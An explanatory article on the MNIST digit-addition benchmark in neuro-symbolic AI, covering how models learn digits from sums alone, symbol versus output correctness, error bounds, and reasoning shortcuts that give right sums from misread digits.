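# Correct sums from misread digits: symbol correctness and output correctness in neural-symbolic addition

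## How a digit-addition model works and the two ways it can be right

Neural-symbolic addition is a small machine-learning task in which a model takes images of two handwritten digits and returns their sum. It belongs to neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit rules such as those of logic and arithmetic. A neural network reads the digits, and a fixed rule adds them. The training data include the correct sum for each pair of images but not the digits they show. A model can therefore return the right sum after misreading the digits, so whether its sums are correct and whether it reads the digits correctly are separate questions.

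The images come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits in greyscale, each 28 by 28 pixels. Models are usually trained on labelled MNIST images to name single digits. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a reasoning task by pairing the images and labelling each pair only with its sum. The DeepProbLog language adds probabilities and neural networks to logic programming, and addition was its first test.

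### From two images to a sum

The model's neural part, the perception network, turns each image into probabilities over the ten digits. Its symbolic layer is a fixed rule that computes the answer from those digits. A value passed from the network to the symbolic layer is called a symbol, or a "concept" in much of the literature. Here every symbol is a digit. In DeepProbLog, the whole program is two lines. One declares a neural network that maps an image to a digit, and the other defines the answer as the sum of the two digits.

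Given images of a 3 and a 5, the perception network computes ten raw scores for each image, one per digit. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives ten positive probabilities that add up to 1. If the first image is read as 3 with probability 0.9 and 8 with probability 0.1, and the second as 5 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, the symbolic layer adds the digits in each possible combination. A 3 and a 5 give 8, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A 3 and a 6 give 9, with probability 0.18. The other two combinations give 13 (0.08) and 14 (0.02). The model answers 8, the most probable sum.

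Write a(i) for the probability that the first image shows digit i, and b(j) for the probability that the second shows digit j. The probability of a sum s is then

P(s) = the total of a(i) × b(j) over all pairs of digits with i + j = s.

Mathematicians call this operation the convolution of the two digit distributions. *NeSyCat Torch* (Schellhorn, Mossakowski and Gehrke, 2026) derives it as the exact meaning of "add the two digits" when the digits are uncertain. It is a special case of a formula that *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives for any rule. In that formula, the probability of an answer is the total probability of all the symbol combinations consistent with it.

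The original model applies one perception network, here called a shared classifier, to each image separately. The same picture of a 3 therefore gets the same reading regardless of its position or the picture next to it. A joint network instead takes in both images at once, so its reading of one may depend on the other. The symbolic layer works the same way with either network.

### Training on sums alone

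Training adjusts the parameters of the perception network (about 44,000 in the original model) to make the correct sums more probable. It does this by reducing a loss, which for each training pair is −log P(s), where s is the labelled sum and P(s) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The true digits do not appear in the loss. Training uses gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps in the direction that reduces the average loss over many pairs.

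In a longer version of their paper, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) work through the sum 1, which is short enough to follow by hand. The first image shows a 0 and the second a 1. Partway through training, the network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. It gives the second image 0.2 for 0 and 0.6 for 1. The remaining probability lies on digits from 2 upwards, which cannot be part of a sum of 1. Two pairs of digits can produce the label:

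- 0 and then 1, with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- 1 and then 0, with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

The probability of the correct sum is therefore 0.50, and the loss is −log 0.50, or about 0.69.

The next step depends on how fast P(1) grows with the probability of each reading. If the network raises the probability that the first image is a 0, P(1) grows at a rate of 0.6, the probability that the second image is the 1 required for a sum of 1. If it raises the probability that the first image is a 1, P(1) grows at a rate of only 0.2. The weight on each reading of one image therefore depends on the current reading of the other.

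Carrying the calculation back through the softmax shows that the step changes each digit's raw score in proportion to the difference between the digit's probability once the sum is known and its current probability. The pair "0 and then 1" accounts for 0.48 of the 0.50, so its probability is 0.96 once the sum is known, and the other pair's is 0.04.

| Reading | Probability now | Probability given a sum of 1 | Push on the raw score |
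|---|---|---|---|
| First image is 0 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.16 |
| First image is 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| Second image is 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.16 |
| Second image is 1 | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.36 |

The training step lowers the score for "first image is 1", even though that reading belongs to a pair that gives the right sum. The step raises the probability of the pair that was already more likely and lowers the probability of the other pair.

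In this example the leading pair happens to be the true one. If the numbers were exchanged, the network would give the first image 0.1 for 0 and 0.8 for 1, and the second image 0.6 for 0 and 0.2 for 1. The probability of the correct sum would still be 0.50 and the loss 0.69, and the pushes would have the same sizes, but they would drive the network towards reading the 0 as a 1 and the 1 as a 0. The two situations can't be distinguished from this training pair alone, only with the help of other pairs. For example, a sum of 0 has a single explanation, two zeros, and since a shared classifier uses the same parameters for every image, what it learns from that pair carries over to the zeros in all the others.

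The number of ordered digit pairs that could explain a label depends on the sum. Sums of 0 and 18 each have one possible pair, sums of 1 and 17 each have two, and so on up to ten for a sum of 9, so a label of 8 leaves nine candidate pairs.

Other neuro-symbolic methods use the sum differently. Marconato and colleagues describe three that researchers have studied closely in work on misread symbols. Abductive learning picks one pair of digits that fits the labelled sum and is close to the network's current reading, then trains the network as if that pair were the true label. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and train the network to increase the degree to which the rule holds. The semantic loss trains a network that outputs the digits and sum directly, and penalizes outputs that break the rule. All three can learn from sums without digit labels,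 but they differ in how they weight the candidate pairs while the network is still unsure.

### Output correct and symbol correct

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, named and formally defined the two ways of being right. Their standard example is the pair above, a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5. A model that reads them as 3 and 5 and answers 8 is right in both ways, while one that reads them as two 4s also answers 8 but is right only about the sum.

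The definitions need three functions for the model and two for the truth. Let x be an input, here a pair of images.

- f is the perception network, which turns x into raw scores.
- g turns the scores into definite symbols. For addition, it picks the digit with the highest score for each image.
- p is the symbolic layer, which turns the symbols into an answer.
- o(x) is the correct answer for x.
- α(x) is the true symbols for x, the digits a person would say the images show.

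A model is **output correct** on x if p(g(f(x))) = o(x), meaning its final answer is correct. It is **symbol correct** on x if g(f(x)) = α(x), meaning the symbolic layer receives the true symbols. Both definitions apply to one input at a time, so a model can be symbol correct on some pairs and not on others. For addition, symbol correctness requires both digits in the right order. A model that reads the 3 as a 5 and the 5 as a 3 is output correct on that pair but not symbol correct.

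Symbol correctness implies output correctness as long as the rule p turns the true symbols into the correct answer, that is, p(α(x)) = o(x). If the model is symbol correct on x, then g(f(x)) = α(x), so its output is p(g(f(x))) = p(α(x)) = o(x), which is the correct answer.

The reverse would require p to give a different answer for every combination of symbols. Addition maps the 100 ordered pairs of digits to 19 sums, and only 0 and 18 come from a single pair, so a correct answer guarantees correct digits only for those two sums.

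If the addition rule is correct, correctly read digits always give the right sum, and misreading exactly one digit always gives a wrong one. The model can misread both digits and still get the right sum, but only if the two errors are equal and opposite, as when it reads the 3 as a 4 and the 5 as a 4. Every input therefore falls into one of three groups: the digits and the sum are all right, the sum is right but both digits are wrong, or the sum is wrong and at least one digit is wrong.

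That last statement assumes that the symbolic layer receives definite digits, and it can fail when the layer works with probabilities. Suppose the model looks at two images of a 0 and gives each a probability of 0.6 of being a 0 and 0.4 of being a 1. The most probable digit is correctly 0 for both images, but the most probable sum is 1, with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, compared with 0.36 for a sum of 0. The most probable sum differs from the sum of the most probable digits only when the readings are this uncertain, but a paper that compares digit and sum scores for a probabilistic model should state how it chose the predicted digits and sums.

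### Measuring the two kinds of correctness

Output accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the final sum is right. Symbol accuracy, as Bembenek and Murray measure it, is the share of test pairs for which the model reads both digits correctly. The symbol-output gap is output accuracy minus symbol accuracy. When the digits are definite and the rule is correct, the gap equals the share of pairs in the middle group, where two errors cancelled, so it cannot be negative.

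Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, trained a shared classifier on sums alone, ten times from different random starting points, and checked 20,000 test pairs in all. The models read both digits correctly in about 96.8 percent of the pairs and gave a wrong sum in the other 3.2 percent. They never misread the digits and still got the sum right. The symbol-output gap was therefore zero, so output accuracy was an exact measure of symbol accuracy in those runs. Xu could establish this only by checking the models' readings against the digit labels.

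Many papers score single digits instead of pairs, and the two figures are not interchangeable. A network that reads 90 percent of digits correctly, with independent errors, reads 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of pairs correctly. So does a network that reads nine of the ten digit classes perfectly and always misreads the tenth, if the digits are drawn evenly. Bembenek and Murray trained 22 models that ended up with this second pattern of errors, with a mean symbol accuracy of 0.79.

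Errors need not be independent, though. If 90 percent of digits are read correctly, symbol accuracy can range from 80 percent, when no pair contains two errors, to 90 percent, when errors always come two to a pair. A misread pair can still give the correct sum only if both digits are wrong, so a digit-level score alone cannot show how large the symbol-output gap is.

Digit scores can also mislead because of how the digits are extracted from the model. Once a model has predicted a sum, one can compute which digits are most probable given that sum. If the network reads the first image clearly as a 3 but gives similar probabilities to 4 and 5 for the second, a predicted sum of 8 makes the second digit a clear 5. On MNIST addition, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reports far higher digit scores after such decoding than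 from the network's raw readings, for every method with a symbolic layer that permits it. The extra accuracy comes from the addition rule, so a test of perception should use the raw readings.

A confusion matrix shows which digits a model confuses. It is a ten-by-ten table with a row for each true digit and a column for each predicted digit (some authors swap the two), and each cell gives the number of times the model read that true digit as that predicted digit. Correct readings lie on the diagonal. A light scatter off the diagonal is ordinary noise, such as an untidy 7 read as a 1. If nearly all of a row's count is in one cell off the diagonal, the network consistently reads that digit as a different one.

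Some of Bembenek and Murray's models produced a stranger pattern, with an empty diagonal and a band on either side of it. Training had got stuck with the network reading each digit sometimes too high and sometimes too low, by the same amount. The errors cancelled if it read one digit of a pair too high and the other too low, but otherwise the sum was wrong. Such models gave the right sum for about half of the test pairs but read almost none of the pairs correctly.

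The confusion matrix counts each image separately and doesn't record which images were paired. If a model reads a 3 as a 4 and a 5 as a 4, the matrix shows the same two errors whether they occurred in one pair, where the sum came out right, or in two different pairs, where both sums came out wrong. A researcher who wants to measure the gap between symbol correctness and output correctness therefore has to examine the pairs.

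Marconato and colleagues also list concept collapse, which can be calculated from the confusion matrix as 1 minus the share of available symbols that the model uses. A network that never outputs a 7 or a 9 uses eight of ten digits, so its collapse is 0.2. The measure detects models that merge digits but not models that swap them. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still uses all ten digits, so its collapse is zero. Like accuracy and the confusion matrix, collapse requires digit labels. MNIST has them, so researchers can withhold the labels during training and use them for scoring, but most practical applications have no comparable labels.

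### Why addition became the standard test

The task spread partly because those hidden labels are convenient. The rule is also exact and familiar, the networks are small enough to train quickly, and there is an obvious baseline, an ordinary network that classifies pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums. Manhaeve and colleagues used this baseline, and their model outperformed it. They also stressed that a digit reader trained on single-digit sums can be used to add longer numbers after a small change to the program.

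Adding longer numbers has since become a main use of the task. Two numbers of N digits each can take 10 to the power 2N combinations of digits, so a method that lists every combination soon fails as N grows. *DeepProofLog* (Jiao, Castellano Ontiveros and colleagues, 2025) calls MNIST addition a popular benchmark and uses it to test how well its method scales, with numbers of up to 500 digits. For comparison, it raises the accuracy of a digit reader, 99.07 percent, to the power 2N to get the chance of reading every digit correctly. That chance is 92.9 percent for four-digit numbers, 15.4 percent for 100-digit numbers and 0.009 percent for 500-digit numbers. The paper's best method reached 37.8 percent on 100-digit numbers, which would take a digit accuracy of about 99.5 percent if no errors cancelled. This digit accuracy is inferred from the accuracy of the sums, because the comparison reports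 only sum accuracy and training time.

Work on misread symbols also uses the task as a control. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) calls digit addition the field's canonical benchmark and uses 54,000 training, 6,000 validation and 10,000 test examples that contain every combination of digits. The paper includes it as a case free of reasoning shortcuts, which are wrong readings of the symbols that still give the right answer on all the training data. The paper's harder tasks are not guaranteed to be free of them.

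The task's simplicity made it popular but has also drawn criticism. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026), a paper on speeding up another neuro-symbolic system, lists addition among the standard tasks, criticizes those tasks for their simple inputs and few symbols, and proposes arithmetic on images of playing cards as a harder replacement. *Casper* (2026) keeps the MNIST digits but lengthens the problem, with sums of up to 1,024 of them. It trains with full supervision and checks both whether the sum is right and whether the predicted digits add up to the predicted sum. For two long numbers, it reports the accuracy of the operands (the numbers being added) separately from the accuracy of the sum.

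## The case that correct sums show correctly read digits

Consistently misreading a digit usually produces some wrong sums, because each digit appears in many different sums. Suppose a shared classifier reads every 3 as a 4. A 3 and a 5 still give 8 if it also reads every 5 as a 4, but then two 5s give 8 instead of 10. A 3 and a 0 would give the correct sum only if the classifier read the 0 as −1, which it cannot do. On this view, a model that adds well over all pairs of digits must have learned the digits. This claim was first inferred from good results and has since been proved for models that read each image separately.

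### Good sums without digit scores

The first evidence came from DeepProbLog. In the 2018 paper, Manhaeve and colleagues plotted its scores on sums against those of two ordinary neural networks. One network took the two images as a single input. The other processed each image with the same pattern-detecting layers before classifying the pair, and it learned faster than the first, but DeepProbLog outperformed both. In the longer 2019 version, Manhaeve and colleagues gave the average percentage of correct test sums for DeepProbLog and a plain network:

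| Training pairs | DeepProbLog | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 97.20 | 93.46 |
| 3,000 | 92.18 | 78.32 |
| 300 | 67.19 | 23.64 |

They explained the difference by noting that the plain network has to learn 100 combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog only has to tell ten digits apart. DeepProbLog's advantage is therefore largest when data are scarce, although its results with 300 pairs varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

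A test with false labels shows more directly how much the addition rule contributes. Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60 percent of the training sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. DeepProbLog still got 92.90 percent of the test sums right, compared with 52.67 percent for the plain network. Only the correct labels consistently agree with a single reading of the digits.

Neither version of the paper reports how many digits DeepProbLog read correctly on this task. The 2019 version plots digit accuracy for a variant in which a third image shows the sum of the first two. Without a correction to the loss, the network soon read every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In ordinary addition, the label gives the sum as a number, so a model that read every image as 0 would get the sum wrong for 99 of the 100 digit pairs.

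Manhaeve and colleagues also used the network trained on single-digit sums, without further training, to add two-digit numbers. It got 93.36 percent of them right, which was not significantly different from the 95.16 percent for a model trained on two-digit sums. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the network had learned the digits. To add 38 and 25, the model in effect adds 3 and 2 for the tens and 8 and 5 for the units, so errors that cancel in single-digit sums cancel here too. A model that gets 97.20 percent of single-digit sums right should get about 0.972 × 0.972 = 94.5 percent of two-digit sums right, whether or not it reads the digits correctly.

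### SMTLayer and the claim of correct encoding

In 2023, Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues made the inference from sums to digits explicit in *Grounding Neural Inference with Satisfiability Modulo Theories*. The symbolic layer of their system, SMTLayer, is an SMT solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic formulas. The perception network outputs each digit as five bits, and the solver computes the sum. If the sum is wrong, the solver identifies a set of bits that cannot all be right given the correct sum, and training pushes those bits towards their opposites.

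They wrote that to make a correct inference, the network "must learn to encode MNIST digits in their correct bitvector representation", where a bitvector is a string of bits. They concluded from this that people can interpret the model's readings and that the model should keep working when the mix of digit pairs changes.

Wang and colleagues trained SMTLayer on 60,000 pairs in which both images showed the same digit, then tested it on all pairs. It got 98.1 percent of the sums right and read about 99 percent of the digits correctly, a normal rate for an MNIST classifier. Scallop, a system that extends DeepProbLog and considers only the most probable combinations of digits, got 33.7 percent of the sums and about half of the digits right after training on the same kind of pairs.

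The claim held for SMTLayer in this experiment, but the general claim needs an argument. Bembenek and Murray quote it and object that it assumes output correctness implies symbol correctness. The SMTLayer paper contains a theorem about training, but the theorem assumes that exactly one set of symbols produces each answer, which is not true of addition. The theorem also requires a convex set of possible perception networks and a convex loss, which deep networks generally do not provide. It also covers a different training procedure from the one used in the experiments.

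Bembenek and Murray concede that symbol correctness and output correctness are more closely related for many symbolic layers of interest. Addition is one such layer, and a short proof shows why.

### Why pairs of equal digits fix the reading

Take a shared classifier that treats all images of the same digit alike, and write r(d) for its reading of the digit d. If the model gets the sum right for every pair of digits, it gets the sum right for pairs of equal digits, so

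r(d) + r(d) = d + d, and therefore r(d) = d.

Two 0s have to give 0, two 1s have to give 2, and so on up to two 9s, which have to give 18. These ten pairs determine all ten readings. SMTLayer's restricted training set contains exactly these pairs, which is why a model could learn from it to add digits it had never seen together.

A real classifier may read images of the same digit differently. It might read one 3 as a 2 and another as a 4, and that pair would still give the correct sum of 6. But no reading of a third 3 gives 6 with both the 2 and the 4, so at least one of those sums would be wrong. In general, let a, b and c be the readings of three images of the digit d. If all three pairings give the right sum, then a + b = b + c = a + c = 2d. The first equality gives a = c and the second gives a = b, so all three readings equal d.

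This version of the proof requires correct sums when the same images appear in new pairings. If each image occurs in only one training pair, correct sums on those pairs are not enough, because the errors in reading a pair's two images could cancel out and no other pair would reveal them.

### Two separate classifiers

A model could also use one network for the first image and another for the second. Correct sums on pairs of equal digits would then no longer show that the digits were read correctly, since the first network could read 3 as 2 while the second reads 3 as 4. Correct sums on the full set of pairs would still show that both networks read every digit correctly.

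Let r(i) be the first network's reading of the digit i, and s(j) the second network's reading of j. If the sums are right for all 100 ordered pairs, then r(i) + s(j) = i + j. Rearranged, this is

r(i) − i = j − s(j).

The left side depends only on i and the right side only on j, so both must equal a constant c. Therefore r(i) = i + c and s(j) = j − c, which means the two networks' readings can differ from the true digits only by constant and opposite shifts.

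The range of the digits rules out any shift. The first network has to read a 0 as c, which cannot be negative, and a 9 as 9 + c, which cannot exceed 9. So c = 0, and both networks read every digit correctly.

A shifted model can still get most sums right. Suppose the first network reads 0 to 8 one too high and 9 as 9, while the second reads 1 to 9 one too low and 0 as 0. The errors cancel in the 81 pairs where both networks shift, and both networks read correctly when the first digit is 9 and the second is 0. If all pairs are equally common, this model gets 82 percent of the sums right but reads both digits correctly in only 1 percent of pairs.

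### From perfect sums to nearly perfect ones

Trained models make some mistakes, so it matters how many digits a model can misread when only a few of its sums are wrong. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) answered this for a broad class of rules in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*. In their main setting, a shared classifier reads k inputs drawn independently from the same source, and a known rule combines the k hidden labels into one answer.

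Their condition on the rule, which Marconato and colleagues call k-unambiguity, is that k copies of one label never give the same answer as k copies of a different label. Addition satisfies this because k × c and k × d differ whenever c and d differ, and multiplication satisfies it too. Exclusive-or, which returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match, fails because two 0s and two 1s both give 0.

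Equal labels matter because a learner might see the same image over and over, which is the least informative data it could face. Every training example then consists of k copies of that image, and if the classifier misreads it, all k labels change together. The error changes the answer only if the rule gives a different result for k copies of the new label. A guarantee for every possible source of data therefore requires k-unambiguity. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved that k-unambiguity is also sufficient. As the probability of a wrong answer falls towards zero, the probability of misreading a single input is at most a constant times the k-th root of the wrong-answer probability.

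For two digits the square root is easy to derive. Assume that the ten digits are equally common and that the two images are independent. Let q be the probability that the classifier reads a particular digit d as a particular wrong digit w. A random image shows d, and the classifier reads it as w, with probability q/10. This happens for both images with probability q²/100, and the model then answers 2w instead of 2d. That is only one of the ways to get a wrong sum, so its probability cannot exceed the sum error ε, the share of pairs with a wrong sum:

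q²/100 ≤ ε, and therefore q ≤ 10√ε.

If 1 percent of the sums are wrong, the bound is 10 × 0.1 = 1, which every probability satisfies. If 0.01 percent are wrong, the bound is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so the classifier reads d as w at most 10 percent of the time. The proof by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth adds up all 90 ways of confusing one digit with another. It bounds the digit error, the share of single images misread, by √(90ε), where ε is the share of wrong sums. This bound is about 95 percent when 1 percent of the sums are wrong and about 9.5 percent when 0.01 percent are.

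These bounds are weak because they count only pairs in which the same mistake happens twice. When a classifier that makes few mistakes does misread a pair, it usually misreads only one digit, which always makes the sum wrong. The paper calls a rule 1-unambiguous if there is at least one position where changing the label always changes the answer. For rules that are both k-unambiguous and 1-unambiguous, as addition is, the digit error shrinks in proportion to the sum error rather than to its root.

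With two digits and a shared classifier, simple counting gives a bound that is useful at ordinary error rates. Let e be the digit error. The classifier reads both digits correctly with probability (1 − e)² and misreads both with probability e². Two errors can cancel only if one reading is too high and the other too low. If a share h of the classifier's errors are too high, two independent errors go in opposite directions with probability 2h(1 − h), which is never more than one half. Hence

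share of correct sums ≤ (1 − e)² + e²/2.

A shared classifier that misreads every image can thus get at most half of the sums right, which is roughly what Bembenek and Murray's stuck models achieved. Once more than half of the sums are right, e is below one third by the inequality, and this limit falls quickly as more sums are right. With 99 percent of the sums right, the digit error is at most about 0.5 percent.

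DeepProbLog's sum accuracy of 97.20 percent limits its digit error rate, e, to about 1.4 percent, provided that its answers match the sums of its most probable digits. Manhaeve and colleagues did not report the digit accuracy, but their sum accuracy implies that it was high, given a shared classifier and randomly drawn pairs. The symbol-output gap can be at most e²/2, which here is about one pair in 10,000. This is consistent with the gap of zero in Xu's runs.

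### How many sums are enough

These inequalities concern error rates over all the pairs that could occur, but a developer sees only a finite training set, so Wang, Tsamoura and Roth also proved a sample-size theorem. It assumes that at least one classifier in the family being considered gets every sum right, and that the family has a finite Natarajan dimension D, a measure of how many different ways its classifiers can label a set of inputs.

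Choose a target digit error t and a small probability of failure δ. For two digits, the theorem states that a classifier with no mistakes on the training sums has a digit error below t, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of training pairs is at least

C × (100/t²) × [D × log(120D) × log(100/t²) + log(1/δ)],

where C is a fixed constant. Apart from the logarithms, halving the target error takes four times as many pairs. Because addition is also 1-unambiguous, a second result replaces 100/t² with 1/t in front of the bracket, so that halving the error takes only about twice as many. The proof of that result needs a small target, at most 1/1600 for two digits. The paper gives no value for C, and D can be very large for a neural network, so the formulas describe how the need for data grows and don't give a practical number of pairs.

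The paper's experiments measured accuracy on single digits, which DeepProbLog's original tests had left out. The labels were weighted sums, such as twice the first digit plus three times the second, and the models had to learn the weights as well as the digits. After training on 4,000 pairs with no digit labels, DeepProbLog read 96 percent of digits correctly, and two related systems, NeuroLog and NeurASP, read 97 and 98 percent. A network trained directly on labels for all 8,000 images in 4,000 pairs reached 96 percent. When the models were given the weights, digit accuracy exceeded 98 percent even with ten digits in each sum.

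Abductive learning read only 9 percent of digits correctly after training on 10,000 weighted sums, about the rate of random guessing. Other methods learned the digits from the same labels, so the choice of training method matters too.

### What the argument needs

The proofs for perfect sums use the full set of digit pairs, though for a shared classifier the ten pairs of equal digits are enough. The theorem on nearly perfect sums instead assumes that the two images are drawn independently from the same source, so any digit that occurs, even a rare one, will sometimes be paired with itself. A dataset that leaves out some pairs may not guarantee this.

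Wang, Tsamoura and Roth give an extreme example with two separate classifiers. The first image always shows a 1 and the second always shows a 7. If the first classifier outputs 7 and the second outputs 1, the sum is always correct even though both digits are always wrong. To exclude such cases, their theorem for several classifiers includes the assumption that each one's error rate stays below some fixed limit under 100 percent. A small set of labelled digits could help to establish this. The shift argument doesn't need the assumption because it uses all 100 pairs.

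The network also has to read each image without seeing the other. The equal-digits proof assumes that both images of a digit get the same reading, but a network that sees both could read the first 3 of a pair as a 2 and the second as a 4 and still get the correct sum of 6. A related failure occurred in the SMTLayer experiments, where the model had to solve handwritten equations of the form ax + b = c for x. In training, a and b were always the same digit, and in testing they varied freely. The model solved 98.2 percent of the test equations in one version of the task, but only 25.4 percent in another, where the network read the whole equation at once. Wang, Vijayakumar and colleagues concluded that this network had learned the bias in the training equations. Marconato and colleagues note that the sample-size theorem covers only networks that read each input separately, and that extending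 it to wider classes is an open problem.

Finally, training has to reach a good fit. Two separate classifiers can score 82 percent on sums while misreading nearly every pair, so a fairly good score is not enough for them. A shared classifier has to get more than half of the sums right before the counting argument rules out that it misreads everything. The sample-size theorem applies only to a classifier that gets every training sum right, and it does not show that gradient descent will find one.

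## The case that correct sums cannot vouch for the digits

With some rules, a model can misread every symbol and still give the right answer on every possible input. Exclusive-or is one such rule, because its answer depends only on whether two bits match. Suppose a model takes images of two handwritten bits and reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. The swap doesn't change whether the bits match, so the model is output correct on every pair but symbol correct on none.

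Bembenek and Murray use this example to argue that training on answers alone cannot, in general, guarantee a symbol-correct model. The correct reading and the swapped one give the same answer for every pair, so they have the same loss on every training set and the same score on every test set. A round mark means 0 and an upright stroke means 1 only by human convention, and the answers contain no information about that convention. For rules like this one, nobody can tell from the answers whether a model is symbol correct, whatever its architecture, training data, training algorithm or output accuracy. The extreme case is a rule that returns the same answer for every input.

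The argument holds only if there is no other source of information about the true symbols. If a developer knew that 70 percent of the bits were 0s, they could tell that a model that read 70 percent of them as 1s had swapped the two. Training the network on a few labelled bits beforehand would also provide such information.

Addition can produce the right answer from the wrong digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), an early paper on the problem, points out that under any rule that allows this, a model that only maximizes accuracy cannot distinguish right symbols from wrong ones.

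### Sixty readings of two sums

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a training set of two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A shared classifier can read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9 if it reads the 5 as whatever brings the total to 9, which gives ten readings of the first pair. Likewise, it can read the 3 as any digit from 0 to 5, which gives six readings of the second pair. The two pairs have no digit in common, so any of the ten readings can go with any of the six. All 10 × 6 = 60 combinations fit the training data perfectly, and 59 of them are wrong. For example, one wrong combination reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4.

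More images of the same two combinations would not rule out any of the 60 readings, even if they included a thousand different handwritten 4s, each next to a 5 and labelled 9. The 60 readings cover only the four digits in the data. The training set does not constrain how the network reads the other six, so including them would multiply the 60 by a million.

Requiring a digit reader to give different digits different names rules out some misreadings, but not all. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) considers the digits 0 to 3 with two training sums, 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. Even if the model must use each of the four digits exactly once, eight readings fit both sums. The model can swap 0 with 3, swap 1 with 2, exchange the two pairs, or combine these changes.

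Takemura and colleagues treat the task as a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. The unknowns are the readings of the digits, the training sums are the constraints, and a reasoning shortcut is any solution other than the intended one. He and Li (2025), in *A learnability analysis on neuro-symbolic learning*, show that a task is learnable if and only if its constraint problem has a single solution. If it has several, the symbol error that remains as the data grow depends on how much the solutions disagree. A digit with the same reading in every solution is therefore safe from shortcuts, even if other digits in the task are not.

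### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

The formal definition describes a model's mistakes as a map from true symbols to predicted symbols. Write g for the true symbols of an input, here an ordered pair such as (3, 5), and m(g) for the symbols the network outputs when it sees images of g. The symbolic layer is p, so p(3, 5) = 8. In the definition that Marconato and colleagues give, the map m is a reasoning shortcut if it meets three conditions:

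- m(g) differs from g for at least one combination of symbols g.
- At least one network in the family being trained can produce m.
- p(m(g)) = p(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

For the swapped bits, m(0, 1) = (1, 0) and m(1, 1) = (0, 0). Both inputs keep their answers, as do the other two, so m is a reasoning shortcut.

The last condition applies only to combinations in the training data, while the first applies to all combinations. Under this definition, a model therefore also has a shortcut if it reads every training pair correctly but misreads a pair it has never seen. If the training data include every combination, a model with a shortcut always misreads something it was trained on.

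A shortcut is deterministic if the network gives one definite output for each g. Other shortcuts are mixtures. Given images of a 3 and a 5, a joint network might assign probability 0.5 to (3, 5) and 0.5 to (4, 4). Both readings add to 8, so the probability of the correct sum is 1 and the loss is zero.

Changing the training method does not remove any deterministic shortcuts. DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning handle uncertain symbols differently, but they all compute the same answer from definite ones, so a map that preserves every training answer for one method preserves them for the others. The semantic loss has the same problem, even though it trains a network to output the answer itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* explains that, from the perception network's side, DeepProbLog's reasoning layer acts exactly like the semantic loss. Mixtures of these shortcuts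 can differ between methods because degrees of truth and probabilities do not always combine the same way.

### Counting the wrong readings

With this definition, counting deterministic shortcuts becomes a matter of checking maps one by one:

number of deterministic shortcuts = (number of maps m that the network can produce and that satisfy p(m(g)) = p(g) for every g in the training data) − 1.

The formula subtracts 1 at the end to exclude the correct reading, which always passes the check. It assumes that an image determines its true symbols, that the symbols determine the answer, and that the image affects the answer only through the symbols. Digit addition meets all three assumptions, apart from the occasional illegible digit.

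The possible maps for exclusive-or can be counted by hand. A joint network processes both bits at once, so it can send each of the four combinations to any of the four, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 maps. To keep the answers right, it has to send (0, 0) and (1, 1), whose answer is 0, to one of those same two combinations, which leaves two choices for each, or four in total. The combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) also have four choices between them, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps give correct answers. One of these reads every bit correctly, and the other 15 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut reads both (0, 0) and (1, 1) as (0, 0), and both (0, 1) and (1, 0) as (0, 1). Its answers are always correct, even though it never reads the first bit as 1.

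A shared classifier has far less freedom, because it must read a bit the same way wherever it appears. Its only four options are to read bits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always return 0, or always return 1. The last two make the bits match in every pair, so the model would always output 0 and get half of the combinations wrong. The swap is therefore the only shortcut available to a shared classifier.

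Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, derive a formula for the number of perfect readings available to a joint network trained on every combination of symbols. If n combinations give the same answer, the network can read each of them as any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. The choices for different answers are independent, so the total is the product of these numbers over all answers. For exclusive-or, that is 2² × 2² = 16, as before.

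For addition, the number of pairs per sum rises from 1 to 10 and falls back to 1, so the product over the 19 sums is

(1¹ × 2² × 3³ × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸.

Exactly one of these readings is correct. The product equals 1 only if every answer has a single explanation, which is rare in neuro-symbolic tasks, according to the paper.

The number of wrong readings does not measure how likely a network is to learn one. Many of the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ readings would require the network to memorize an arbitrary output for each pair, and some readings may be much easier to learn than others. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that the theory shows only that shortcuts can occur.

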